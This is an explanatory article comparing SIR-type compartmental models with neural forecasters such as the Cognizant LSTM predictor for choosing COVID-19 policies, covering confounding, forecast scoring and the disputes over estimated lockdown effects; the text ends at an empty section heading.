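# Learned epidemic forecasters and compartmental models as guides to policy: calibration, interpretability and the record from COVID-19

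## What a policy forecast must get right

Epidemic models are equations or computer programs that describe how an infectious disease spreads through a population. Health agencies use them to estimate how many people will fall ill, how many hospital beds they will need, and how far a measure such as closing schools would change those numbers. In the eighteenth century, Bernoulli used differential calculus to work out how much life expectancy would gain from variolation, the forerunner of vaccination, against smallpox. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used two kinds of model to estimate what alternative restrictions would do and which a government should choose. A compartmental model divides the population into states, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and has an equation for each flow between them. A neural forecaster is a neural network, a program with many adjustable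 weights, which its developers train on past epidemic data until its outputs match what happened next. The neural forecasters discussed here also take past government restrictions as input.

### The epidemic in three equations

Kermack and McKendrick developed the simplest compartmental model, SIR, early in the twentieth century. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write N for the whole population and S, I and R for the numbers of susceptible, infectious and recovered people. The three numbers change over time at these rates:

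dS/dt = −β × S × I / N

dI/dt = β × S × I / N − γ × I

dR/dt = γ × I

The contact rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day, so 1/γ is the average length of the infectious period. New infections move people from S to I in proportion to β, to the number of infectious people, and to S/N, the chance that a person they meet is still susceptible. Each day a fraction γ of the people in I moves to R. The SEIR model adds a fourth compartment, E, for people who carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on.

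The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀: the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. (The letter has nothing to do with the recovered compartment.) If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1 per day, R₀ is 3. Rearranging the second equation gives

dI/dt = (R₀ × S/N − 1) × γ × I

so infections grow when R₀ × S/N is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. That product is the reproduction number at time t, Rₜ. With an R₀ of 3 the epidemic turns once fewer than a third of the population remain susceptible, and it ends before everyone has caught the disease. The SIR equations put the final share at about 94% for an R₀ of 3 and about 58% for an R₀ of 1.5, if nobody is immune at the start.

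Governments can make infections start falling sooner by lowering β. Non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) do this without drugs or vaccines, for example by closing schools or limiting gatherings. How much an NPI changes transmission is its policy effect, and small errors in estimating it can matter a great deal. Suppose that R₀ is 3, almost everyone is susceptible, and a package of NPIs cuts β by 70%. Then Rₜ is 0.9, and 1,000 infectious people become about 550 after sixty days. If the true cut is 60%, Rₜ is 1.2, and the 1,000 become about 3,300.

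Nobody observes Rₜ directly. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate it, in which new infections today equal Rₜ times a weighted sum of past infections, with weights based on the typical time between one infection and the next. In practice, infections have to be inferred from case reports, which are incomplete and late, vary with the day of the week, and record the date of the test or symptoms instead of the date of infection. Different teams' estimates of Rₜ for Germany from COVID-19 data sometimes differed substantially. Compartmental models and neural forecasters both have to learn from these imperfect counts.

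### A daily record of what governments ordered

To learn about policies, a model also needs data on them. Most neural forecasters of this kind used the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) documents the tracker in full. More than 1,500 trained volunteers converted information from government websites and news reports into standard codes for 185 countries and territories and 210 states, provinces and other subnational units, for every day from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. The tracker has 25 indicators and over 8 million data points.

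Most indicators are ordinal scales of strictness. For schools, 0 means they were open much as before the pandemic, 1 that all levels taught in person under significant safety protocols, 2 that some levels were closed, and 3 that no pupils attended in person. Many indicators also have a variable marking whether the policy applied everywhere or only in some regions. The team rescaled the indicators and averaged them into indices from 0 to 100, including the Stringency Index. Hale and colleagues warn that such an index loses detail, which can bias a study if the missing detail is correlated with the outcome.

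The Oxford tracker is a remarkable but coarse resource. Its ordinal codes rank policy levels without showing whether the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 2 to 3, and two countries with the same code can have quite different school weeks. The codes also describe official policy, and actual behaviour may differ. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Kenya in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation put the figure near 90%. The tracker records the sequence of policies but does not establish their effects. When the Blavatnik School of Government, the Oxford department that ran the tracker, announced the final dataset, Hale remarked that there was "still much to learn about what works best".

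### Three questions that sound alike

During an epidemic, a health minister may ask what will happen, what would happen if the policy changed, and which policy to choose. Each question requires something different from a model.

In *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023) define forecasts as unconditional statements about the future, whereas scenario projections state what would happen if certain conditions held. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, use the term counterfactual prediction for estimates of how the world would look if it had been different.

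A network trained on past records learns P(cases | policy observed), the distribution of cases in the places and weeks where a given policy was in force. A minister considering a change of policy needs a different distribution, P(cases | do(policy)), which describes the cases that would follow if the government set the policy, regardless of why governments chose it in the past. The operator do() marks an action rather than an observation.

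A policy can be associated with more cases even when it reduces them. Suppose that half of all weeks are surges and half are quiet, and that governments close schools in 80% of surges and 20% of quiet weeks. With schools open, a surge week has 400 cases and a quiet week 100. Closing schools cuts both by a quarter, to 300 and 75. In the records, weeks with closed schools average 255 cases and weeks with open schools 160, because most closures happen during surges. A forecaster that knows only the school policy should therefore predict more cases when schools are closed. Yet closing schools every week would give an average of 187.5 cases, compared with 250 if they never closed. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding.

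Hernán and colleagues give a medical example of the same mistake. Past hospitalization is a good predictor of death among heart-failure patients, but nobody would suggest cutting admissions to reduce deaths. They allow that the distinction between predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action fades when a system's rules are completely known, as in the board game Go, because a program can then compute the result of any move. A compartmental model is somewhat similar because it has explicit rules and represents a policy as a change to one of them. Its estimate of a policy's effect is only as good as those rules and their parameter values, and for an epidemic both are partly guesswork.

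The minister's last question, which policy to choose, needs more than a prediction. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Prediction to Prescription* that predictive models do not recommend policies by themselves. People can use a model to compare hypothetical policies, but only the ones they think of. Miikkulainen and colleagues therefore used two models. A predictor, in their case an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), estimates the outcome of a policy. A prescriptor proposes policies, and a search procedure improves the prescriptor by testing its proposals on the predictor. The search aimed to keep down both cases and the number and strictness of restrictions, so it produced a range of compromises from which a person would choose.

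The prescriptor interacts only with the predictor, not with the real epidemic, so any error in the predictor's counterfactual predictions passes into the recommendation. The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, an international competition in 2020 and 2021, had the same difficulty. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, explain that one region could not carry out several teams' policies at once, so the organisers evaluated the proposals with a predictor.

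### The more accurate model can give the worse advice

A hypothetical government must decide whether to keep its restrictions for another week. The table compares two models' predictions for both options with the true outcomes, which nobody can observe in full.

| Policy | True cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep restrictions | 100 | 101 | 120 |
| Lift restrictions | 150 | 95 | 180 |
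| Effect of lifting | +50 | −6 | +60 |

Suppose that 100 cases will follow if the government keeps restrictions and 150 if it lifts them. The government keeps them, and model A's forecast is off by 1 case while model B's is off by 20. If similar weeks follow, A will score better than B in forecast comparisons. But A wrongly predicts fewer cases without restrictions than with them, so a government that relied on it would lift them and get 150 cases. B predicts 120 cases with restrictions and 180 without. Both forecasts are a fifth too high, but B correctly predicts that lifting restrictions raises cases by half.

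Model A need not be badly built. If governments in the training data tended to lift restrictions when cases were already falling, lifted restrictions will be associated with low case counts, and a network that reproduces this pattern will forecast well as long as governments keep behaving that way. More weeks of data under the same policy would improve A's forecast of 101 but do little for its forecast of 95.

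Model B's bias can also lead to a wrong decision. A government that weighs cases against the harm of restrictions might keep them only if they avert more than 55 cases. Model B predicts that they avert 60, so the government would keep them, even though they actually avert 50 and should be lifted. Ranking the options correctly is enough when only the number of cases matters, but a government that also considers the harm of restrictions needs a roughly accurate estimate of the policy's effect.

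The problem can be worse in medicine, where a model can harm patients and still predict well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model ranks them low and they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. They therefore die even earlier, and the model separates long from short survivors better than before. The paper proves that a model's good performance on historical data does not guarantee that a policy based on it will help.

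A forecast of a surge may lead a government to tighten restrictions, and the surge then does not occur. The forecast scores badly, although it may have been very useful.

### Scoring the uncertainty

Epidemic forecasts now usually include probabilities, because a single number for next week's cases doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Three measures are commonly used to judge these forecasts.

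Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rising admissions on 50 occasions, admissions should rise on about 35 of them. If they rise on only 25, the forecaster was overconfident. But van Amsterdam and colleagues found that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed outcomes.

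Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, and 90% intervals should have about 90% coverage. If 200 such intervals contain the outcome 130 times, coverage is 65% and the intervals are too narrow. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater signals, computes coverage across locations, as the share whose interval contains the actual value on a given date. A forecaster with no skill can still reach 90% coverage by giving an absurdly wide interval nine times in ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

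The weighted interval score (WIS) closes that loophole by charging for width as well as for misses; lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the score of a single interval. Let the interval run from l to u, let its nominal level be 1 − α (so α is 0.2 for an 80% interval), and let y be the outcome. The interval score is

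For an observed value y, the interval score of a central (1 − α) prediction interval from l to u is the interval's width, (u − l), plus a penalty of (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

The WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast m. It multiplies each interval score by its α/2, sums the results, adds half the distance between y and m, and divides the total by K + ½.

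Suppose two forecasts both have a median of 100 cases, but one has an 80% interval of 80 to 120 and the other 60 to 140. If 110 cases occur, both intervals contain the outcome, and the narrow forecast gets the better (lower) weighted interval score (WIS), 6.0 against 8.7. If 130 occur, the outcome is 10 above the narrow interval, and a penalty of ten times that distance is added to the interval's width of 40. The narrow forecast's WIS is then 19.3, compared with 15.3 for the wide one.

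The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in the United States, asked for a median and 11 intervals with levels from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score (WIS) is a proper score, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. It also gives credit for near misses, which the older logarithmic score does not. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, centred on 60 and 80, when 190 are needed. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better logarithmic score because it is more spread out, but the one centred on 80 gets the better WIS and would have led to better preparation.

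Calibration, coverage and the WIS all compare a forecast with an observed outcome. For model A in the table, they could use only the 100 cases that occurred with the restrictions kept in place, because the 150 that would have occurred without them were not observed. Hernán and colleagues note that metrics computed from the data cannot assess the accuracy of causal estimates, even if the measurements are perfect.

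### What trust means for a policy model

A model can therefore be trustworthy for forecasting but not for advising on policy. To guide policy, it must first rank the options correctly and estimate the differences between them closely enough to weigh against their costs. The ranking should also hold under other plausible assumptions about the disease. Runge and colleagues recommend scenario designs that test each policy option under different assumptions about uncertain factors, such as two values of R₀, to see whether the best option changes. Six of the first 17 rounds of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected scenario projections from several teams, used this design.

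A policy forecast must state its uncertainty accurately, for untried policies as much as for the one in force. Model A would be worse with a tight interval around 95 than with a wide one, because the wide interval would at least show the government that the case for lifting was weak.

The causal conclusions behind a recommendation rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, so epidemiologists must be able to find and dispute those assumptions. In a compartmental model, they can look up how much a school closure is assumed to reduce the transmission rate, β. Miikkulainen and colleagues concede that data-driven models "do not explain how the given outcomes are produced".

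Finally, users need a warning when a model is applied to conditions its data don't cover, because a new variant has arrived, vaccination has changed who is susceptible, or the policy has no precedent in the records. Memon and colleagues observe that any forecast for a new intervention depends on assumptions about how transmission, behaviour and reporting would respond, and that these are often unstated or missing from the model. A neural network will still return a number for such a policy, and it will look as firm as the network's forecast for next week.

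## How a compartmental model represents a policy

To represent a policy in a compartmental model, the modeller lowers the contact rate, β, while the policy is in force and leaves the rest of the equations unchanged. Miikkulainen and colleagues describe this as the usual way of adding non-pharmaceutical interventions to epidemiological models. The predicted epidemic then depends on the size of the cut, the recovery rate, and how many people are still susceptible.

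### The transmission-rate formula

A common way to write the cut is

β(t) = β₀ × exp(−[a₁ × s₁(t) + a₂ × s₂(t) + …])

Here β₀ is the contact rate before any measures. The stringency sₖ(t) of measure k on day t runs from 0 (not in force) to 1 (fully in force), and a modeller can obtain it by rescaling the Oxford tracker's codes. The coefficient aₖ is the strength of the measure's effect. With aₖ = 0.92, a measure in full force multiplies β by exp(−0.92), or about 0.4, which cuts transmission by 60%. A 70% cut needs aₖ = 1.20.

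The exponential keeps β above zero no matter how many measures a government adds. It also makes their effects multiply. If one measure cuts transmission by 26% (a = 0.3) and another by 39% (a = 0.5), the two together cut it by 55%, since the second acts only on the transmission that remains after the first.

The formula also assumes that the step from s = 0 to 0.5 produces the same proportional cut as the step from 0.5 to 1, which the tracker's codes do not establish. It gives closing bars the same proportional effect whether or not offices are open, while Miikkulainen and colleagues argue that NPIs interact in nonlinear ways. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* that when measures interact, the fitted effect of a measure is its average additional effect on top of the other policies in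 force in the data. An estimate from places that closed everything at once is therefore a poor guide to the effect of closing schools alone.

### From the contact rate to the curve

A disease with a transmission rate β₀ of 0.6 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day has an R₀ of 3 and an average infectious period of five days. While almost everyone is susceptible, the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ, or 0.4 a day, and doubles in less than two days. A policy that cuts β by 60%, to 0.24, slows growth to 0.04 a day, while a 70% cut lowers β to 0.18 and makes infections decline at a rate of 0.02 a day. In this example, an error of ten percentage points in the assumed effect of the policy can change the forecast from decline to growth.

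The corresponding values of Rₜ, 1.2 and 0.9, are the same as in the earlier example of a package of NPIs, but the infectious period here is five days instead of ten. Each generation of infections therefore follows the last twice as fast, and the error has a larger effect. After sixty days, 1,000 infectious people become about 11,000 under the 60% cut and about 300 under the 70% cut. The cut needed to stop growth is 1 − 1/R₀, which here is two-thirds.

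These rates hold only at the start, because each infection removes someone from the susceptible pool. The growth rate at any time is β × S/N − γ. Under a permanent 60% cut, growth stops once a sixth of the population has caught the disease, and the epidemic ends after infecting 31%, compared with 94% if nobody intervenes.

Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, show how to find such totals without simulating the epidemic day by day. If S and I are shares of the population and R is the reproduction number at the outset, S + I − ln(S)/R stays constant throughout an SIR epidemic. It starts at 1, and I peaks when S has fallen to 1/R, so the largest share of people infectious at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. That is 30% for an R of 3 and 1.5% for an R of 1.2.

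The method can also represent a delayed policy. If a government acts only after 10% of the population has caught the disease, a 60% cut gives a peak of 6.7% of people infectious, and a 70% cut gives 6.5%. Because 6.5% are already infectious when the government acts, the stronger measure can barely lower the peak, but it still prevents many later infections.

### What happens when the restriction ends

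Lifting a restriction returns β to β₀. Whether infections rise again depends on how many people are still susceptible, which the equations track. The table is for the same disease, with an R₀ of 3. The government imposes each restriction near the start of the epidemic, keeps it until infections have almost died out, and then lifts it entirely while a few cases remain.

| Cut in transmission | Infected during the restriction | Infected afterwards | Total infected | Largest share infectious at once |
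|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94% | 30% |
| 40% | 73% | almost none | 73% | 12% |
| 50% | 58% | 16% | 74% | 6% |
| 60% | 31% | 56% | 87% | 11% |
| 70% | almost none | 94% | 94% | 30% |

The 70% cut prevents the most infections while it lasts but the fewest overall. It leaves nearly everyone susceptible, so the epidemic that follows is as large as if the government had done nothing, only later. The 50% cut allows an epidemic that infects 58% of people, leaving 42% susceptible. When the cut is then lifted, Rₜ is 3 × 0.42, or about 1.25, and the second wave is small.

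A modeller can derive this rebound without having observed a government lift a restriction, because it follows from the number of susceptible people. Gog and Hollingsworth note that the simple model has no latent period and assumes even mixing and lasting immunity, the last of which is wrong for COVID-19. They recommend it as a benchmark for more complex models. A strong restriction delays infections, and if a vaccine arrives before the restriction ends, the 94% in the last row may never fall ill, so the table does not make a case for mild restrictions.

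### Report 9: assumed effects

In March 2020 there was hardly any evidence on what closing down a European country would do, so modellers had to assume the effects. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Imperial College London's Report 9, did this for Great Britain and the United States. Its model is much more detailed than SIR because it simulates individual people in households, schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods, but policies still enter through assumed changes in contacts.

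| Measure | Assumed change in contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms isolate for 7 days | 75% fewer outside the home | 70% |
| Their households quarantine for 14 days | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home | 50% |
| Over-70s keep their distance | 50% fewer at work, 25% more at home, 75% fewer elsewhere | 75% |
| Everyone keeps their distance | 25% fewer at work, 25% more at home, school contacts unchanged, 75% fewer elsewhere | all households |
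| All schools and three-quarters of universities close | 50% more at home for students' families, 25% more in the community | – |

Increases in contact matter as much as cuts. In this model, closing schools achieves little by itself, partly because pupils who stay away from school meet other people instead. Ferguson and colleagues described their assumptions as plausible and largely pessimistic. They set R₀ at 2.4, tested values from 2.0 to 2.6, and assumed that 0.9% of infected people die.

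Ferguson and colleagues' model projected that 81% of people would catch the virus if there were no measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a scenario they called unlikely. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The best three-month package short of suppression (holding R below 1) combined isolation, household quarantine and distancing by the over-70s. It would halve deaths and cut peak demand for intensive care by two-thirds, but that demand would still be eight times what hospitals could supply. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

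Ferguson and colleagues' figures for three-month measures include deaths from the rebound after the measures ended. Isolation and household quarantine, introduced early, reduced deaths by 31% at an R₀ of 2.4. Adding distancing by the whole population cut that reduction to 13%. Adding school closure to the best package lowered the reduction in deaths from 49% to 29%. In both cases the stronger package left more people susceptible when it ended. Ferguson and colleagues therefore proposed switching distancing and school closure on whenever weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold, and off when they fell. In their simulations, distancing was in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

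The projections for suppression are also much more sensitive to R₀ than the projection for doing nothing. As R₀ rises from 2.0 to 2.6, projected deaths over two years without any measures rise by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. With isolation, household quarantine and general distancing, triggered at 100 weekly intensive-care cases, projected deaths more than double, from 47,000 to 110,000. Those measures hold R close to 1, where small errors in R matter most. Ferguson and colleagues found that the ranking of the policies, unlike the death counts, was insensitive to R₀ within their range.

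The assumed cut in transmission is another input besides R₀, and Gog and Hollingsworth warn that the results of any model are likely to be highly sensitive to it. They also show how to check a complex model against a simple one. An earlier Imperial College analysis, which advisers to the British government considered in February 2020, projected that closing schools and universities would reduce total infections by 6% to 11%, depending on R₀. In the SIR model, a cut in transmission of about 10% to 15% gives the same result. A reader can then question whether closing schools cuts transmission by that much.

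In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files that reproduce the results tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person runs the code behind a publication. The certificate confirms that the published numbers follow from the assumptions, but it is not evidence that the assumptions are correct.

### Effects inferred from deaths

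By May 2020, researchers could estimate the effects of policies from data. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) did this for five kinds of measure in 11 European countries in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They inferred infections from deaths because countries detected only a small fraction of infections and kept changing whom they tested.

In Flaxman and colleagues' model, new infections depend on Rₜ and on past infections, as in the usual method of estimating Rₜ. A fixed fraction of infected people die, after a delay that varies from person to person. Rₜ starts at a value specific to each country and changes only on days when a government introduces a measure. Each measure is assumed to have the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the effect of the last one introduced can vary somewhat between countries. A Bayesian procedure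 then finds the range of effects of the measures for which predicted deaths resemble reported ones. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, explain that models of this type are closely related to compartmental ones, and that the standard SIR model is a special case.

The estimated reproduction number fell from an average of about 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 by 4 May, and was below 1 in all 11 countries. Flaxman and colleagues attributed almost all of the fall to lockdown, with an estimated reduction of 81% (95% credible interval 75% to 87%). They could not separate the effects of the other four measures, which governments had introduced within days of each other.

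Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that the measures had together averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.5 million. They compared the fitted model with one in which Rₜ stays at its starting value. The paper also gives about 129,000 reported deaths among 12 to 15 million infections, which implies that roughly 1% of infected people died. At that rate, the model with constant Rₜ requires well over 300 million infections among the 375 million inhabitants of the 11 countries, within a few months and with nobody becoming more careful as deaths mounted. Flaxman and colleagues call the estimate illustrative. They point out that it ignores how people would have changed their behaviour without orders, which makes it too high, and the extra deaths in overwhelmed hospitals, which makes it too low.

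### Did lockdown work, or did it come last?

The estimate of deaths averted does not depend on how the fall in transmission is divided among the measures, but the 81% reduction attributed to lockdown does, and critics soon disputed it. Under the formula, a fall in Rₜ from 3.8 to 0.66 means that the effects of all the measures, the values of aₖ, must add up to about 1.75. An 81% cut for lockdown accounts for 1.66 of that. Deaths follow infections by weeks, and the delay varies, so a series of deaths is an imprecise record of when transmission fell. Such data can determine the sum well but leave the shares of measures introduced a few days apart almost undetermined.

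Critics ran the published code and examined its results for Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. They found that the model attributed a 71% reduction in Rₜ to Sweden's ban on public events, although the same ban had an average effect of less than 2% in the other ten countries. The ban was the last measure recorded for Sweden, and the model's special allowance for last measures meant that the whole decline could be attributed to it. Without the allowance, the model no longer fitted the Swedish deaths. Small, defensible changes to the definitions, such as whether a ban on gatherings began with a limit of 500 people or of 50, changed which measure came last and so which one the decline was attributed to. The critics agreed that the measures had reduced transmission, but objected that the model could not determine how much each had contributed and that its narrow intervals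 hid this uncertainty.

Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions...*, applied three models to 14 European countries. Two came from Imperial College, one driven by government measures and the other by people's recorded mobility, and the third used both. In the first model, lockdown was the most effective measure in the original 11 countries. In the mobility model, it had little or no benefit, because Rₜ was already very low when governments imposed it. In the combined model, banning public events helped and lockdown had no consistent effect. The data supported the mobility model best.

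That is strong evidence that the attribution is fragile, but weaker evidence that lockdowns did nothing. People move about less partly because of a lockdown, so a model that already accounts for mobility will estimate only a small separate effect for the order itself.

Flaxman and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, reporting that the estimated effects of lockdown stayed large in every country even when the model let them differ freely between countries. In the 2022 paper, Bhatt and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, defended sharing information between countries. They argued that separate models for each country would give noisy estimates early in an epidemic, that a single model for all would ignore real differences, and that the later course of the epidemic had borne out their approach. They also acknowledged that NPIs and mobility are confounded.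 The later course of the epidemic is good support for the claim that the measures together had pushed Rₜ below 1, but it does not help to separate the effects of measures that governments imposed in the same fortnight.

More data have not settled the matter. Germany's official evaluation covered 16 states from March 2020 to August 2021 and fitted a version of the same formula, in which the logarithm of R is a sum of effects, with 51 variables for measures. *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed its data with nine statistical methods. Most gave much wider intervals than the official ones and could link only a few measures, such as restrictions in public spaces, to R with any confidence. Even those effects were hard to distinguish from that of physical distancing, which had come into force at about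 the same time. In the official evaluation, the best-fitting delay between a measure and its effect was minus one day. A measure cannot work before it starts, so either the timing in the data is off or people had begun to change their behaviour before the orders took effect.

### Different parameters, the same early curve

A modeller can avoid these disputes by considering the epidemic before any measures, but early case counts reveal only the growth rate, β − γ, and many pairs of values give the same rate. For all three diseases in the next table, cases initially grow at a rate of 0.4 per day, so early case curves cannot distinguish them.

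| Average infectious period | γ | β₀ | R₀ | Growth per day after a 60% cut | Total infected with no measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | +0.10 | 99% |
| 5 days | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | +0.04 | 94% |
| 2.5 days | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.08 | 80% |

Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. Here their values matter little for next week's forecast, which needs only the growth rate. They matter a great deal for the policy question, because the same 60% cut makes one epidemic shrink and leaves another doubling about once a week.

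Even when the effect of a policy is fitted to data, the estimate depends partly on the modeller's choice of γ. If growth falls to 0.04 a day after a restriction, the cut in transmission is 72% for the disease with the ten-day infectious period and 45% for the one with the 2.5-day period. Flaxman and colleagues found the same dependence in their starting values, which were lower when they assumed a shorter time between one infection and the next.

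The number of infections is also unknown. Suppose that 10,000 people have died in a region of 12 million and that deaths are falling. If 1% of infected people die, one million have caught the virus, the fall must be due to restrictions or caution, and lifting the restrictions would start a new wave. If 0.1% die, ten million have caught it, and deaths may be falling because few people are left to infect. Bhatt and colleagues report that a badly chosen fatality rate can produce two sets of plausible solutions, one in which immunity explains the fall and another in which the measures do.

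Modellers deal with this by using information from other sources. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, modelled London's first wave with 16 age groups. They took the latent period, infectious period, fatality rates and contact patterns between age groups from the literature. They then used weekly deaths to estimate only two quantities, R₀ (confined to between 1.3 and 3) and the average delay in reporting a death. Antibody surveys, which show how many people have been infected, are especially useful because they can be used to distinguish between the two explanations of falling deaths. Flaxman and colleagues found that a large Spanish survey agreed closely with their estimate for Spain.

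A modeller who fixes γ at 0.2 is making an assumption, however good the source of that value. The resulting intervals leave out the uncertainty about γ and can have poor coverage for that reason alone. *On the effectiveness of COVID-19 restrictions and lockdowns* adds that errors in uncertain parameters can propagate through models of exponential growth. An error of 0.02 a day in the growth rate changes a one-week forecast by about 15%. Over ninety days, it changes the projection sixfold if the loss of susceptible people has not yet slowed the epidemic. Flaxman and colleagues therefore claim validity for their predictions only over short horizons, and Bhatt and colleagues advise readers to treat the output of epidemic models as scenarios, since policies and behaviour keep changing.

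## How a neural forecaster learns from policy histories

A compartmental model needs values for the infectious period and the effect of each policy measure to make projections, and early data leave both uncertain. Miikkulainen and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing these values. They argued that records of infections and policies already reflect the unknown epidemiological, cultural and economic influences, so with enough data a network can predict outcomes "without having to understand precisely how they emerge". Because the epidemic reached countries at different times, a network could also learn from the countries hit first and forecast for the rest.

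Researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, and the University of Texas at Austin built the predictor in the spring of 2020. It is a small network that trained in under five minutes on a laptop, though it has about 9,700 adjustable weights, compared with the SIR model's two parameters. Much of the network's behaviour nevertheless comes from a few lines of algebra that its designers wrote around it.

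### Three weeks of cases and policies

For each country and day, the network receives the growth ratios of the past 21 days. Miikkulainen and colleagues compute each ratio by averaging new cases over the latest seven days, which evens out erratic reporting, and dividing the result by the previous day's average. A growth ratio of 1.04 means cases are rising by 4% a day. The paper writes this ratio as R, but it is not the reproduction number. For a disease with a five-day infectious period, a growth ratio of 1.04 corresponds to an Rₜ of 1.2. Ratios put Belgium and the United States on the same scale, so one network can learn from both.

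The other input is the level of eight NPIs on each of the same 21 days, taken from the Oxford tracker. The NPIs cover schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, movement within the country and international travel. Each is scored from 0 to a maximum of 2, 3 or 4. Miikkulainen and colleagues left out the tracker's economic and public-health indicators because they expected these to affect the spread less directly. About two weeks pass between an infection and its detection, so a three-week window covers the delay before a measure affects the case counts.

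The network receives no other information about a country, such as its name, the age of its people, or how many tests it carries out. It is trained to predict cases because they are more numerous than deaths and form a smoother series, although most researchers consider deaths more reliable.

### Two branches and one multiplication

The network calculates tomorrow's growth ratio as

predicted growth ratio = (1 − g) × h

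where h depends only on the past growth ratios and g only on the past policy levels. The value of g always lies between 0 and 1, and h is never negative. If h is 1.25 and g is 0.22, the predicted ratio is 0.975, and cases fall by 2.5% a day.

Each of the two functions is an LSTM with 32 units. An LSTM processes its input one day at a time and carries a memory, here 32 numbers, from each day to the next. Gates, which are weighted sums squashed to between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new day's input to add. A school closure on the third day of the window can therefore affect the result on the last day. A final layer combines the 32 numbers into one.

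Training starts from random weights. The program predicts the next day's ratio for a batch of examples, measures the average absolute error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. It stops when the error on a randomly chosen tenth of the examples has not improved for 20 passes through the data. That tenth is a weak check, because the examples for two consecutive days share 20 of their 21 days of input. A stronger test is the network's accuracy on a later fortnight that its designers kept out of training.

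The factor (1 − g) looks like the cut in the contact rate β in a compartmental model, but it multiplies the whole growth ratio. In the SIR equations, even if a policy stops all transmission, the number of infectious people falls only as fast as they recover, or by about 20% a day for a five-day infectious period. The network's formula has no such floor, so the predicted ratio goes to zero as g approaches 1.

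Miikkulainen and colleagues interpret h as the disease's inherent growth and g as the effect of policies. The inputs do not separate the two cleanly, because past growth already reflects past policies. Suppose that cases have been flat for three weeks in two countries, one in lockdown and one with no restrictions. The function h receives the same 21 numbers for both and gives the same output. If lockdown has any effect on g, the predictor must then forecast lower growth in the locked-down country, even if cases stay flat in both. No weights can fit both countries unless g is the same for lockdown and no restrictions, so training produces a compromise.

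### Fixing the direction of a policy's effect

The designers required every weight in g, except one constant in the final layer, to be zero or positive. After each training step, the program replaces any of these weights that has become negative with its absolute value. Policy levels are never negative, so raising a level can never lower any quantity inside this LSTM, or g itself. For a given case history, a stricter policy can therefore never raise the growth that the network predicts for the next day.

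Miikkulainen and colleagues introduced the constraint to get sensible behaviour from a small amount of data. It also blocks the most obvious consequence of confounding, which is that a network trained on closures imposed during surges learns to associate strict policies with more cases.

The constraint fixes only the direction of the effect, so a network in which policies made no difference would also satisfy it. When the records associate a measure with rising cases, the network cannot learn a harmful effect, and the closest it can come is no effect. A small learned effect may therefore mean either that the measure did little or that the records misleadingly associated it with rising cases. The constraint also does not establish that the network has learned the true size of the causal effect.

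The guarantee also covers only one day. A stricter policy lowers tomorrow's predicted ratio, which then becomes an input to h for the day after. Because the designers did not constrain h, a lower ratio on one day could lead to a higher one later. Recent growth usually persists, so h probably rises with its inputs most of the time.

### Counting who is left to infect

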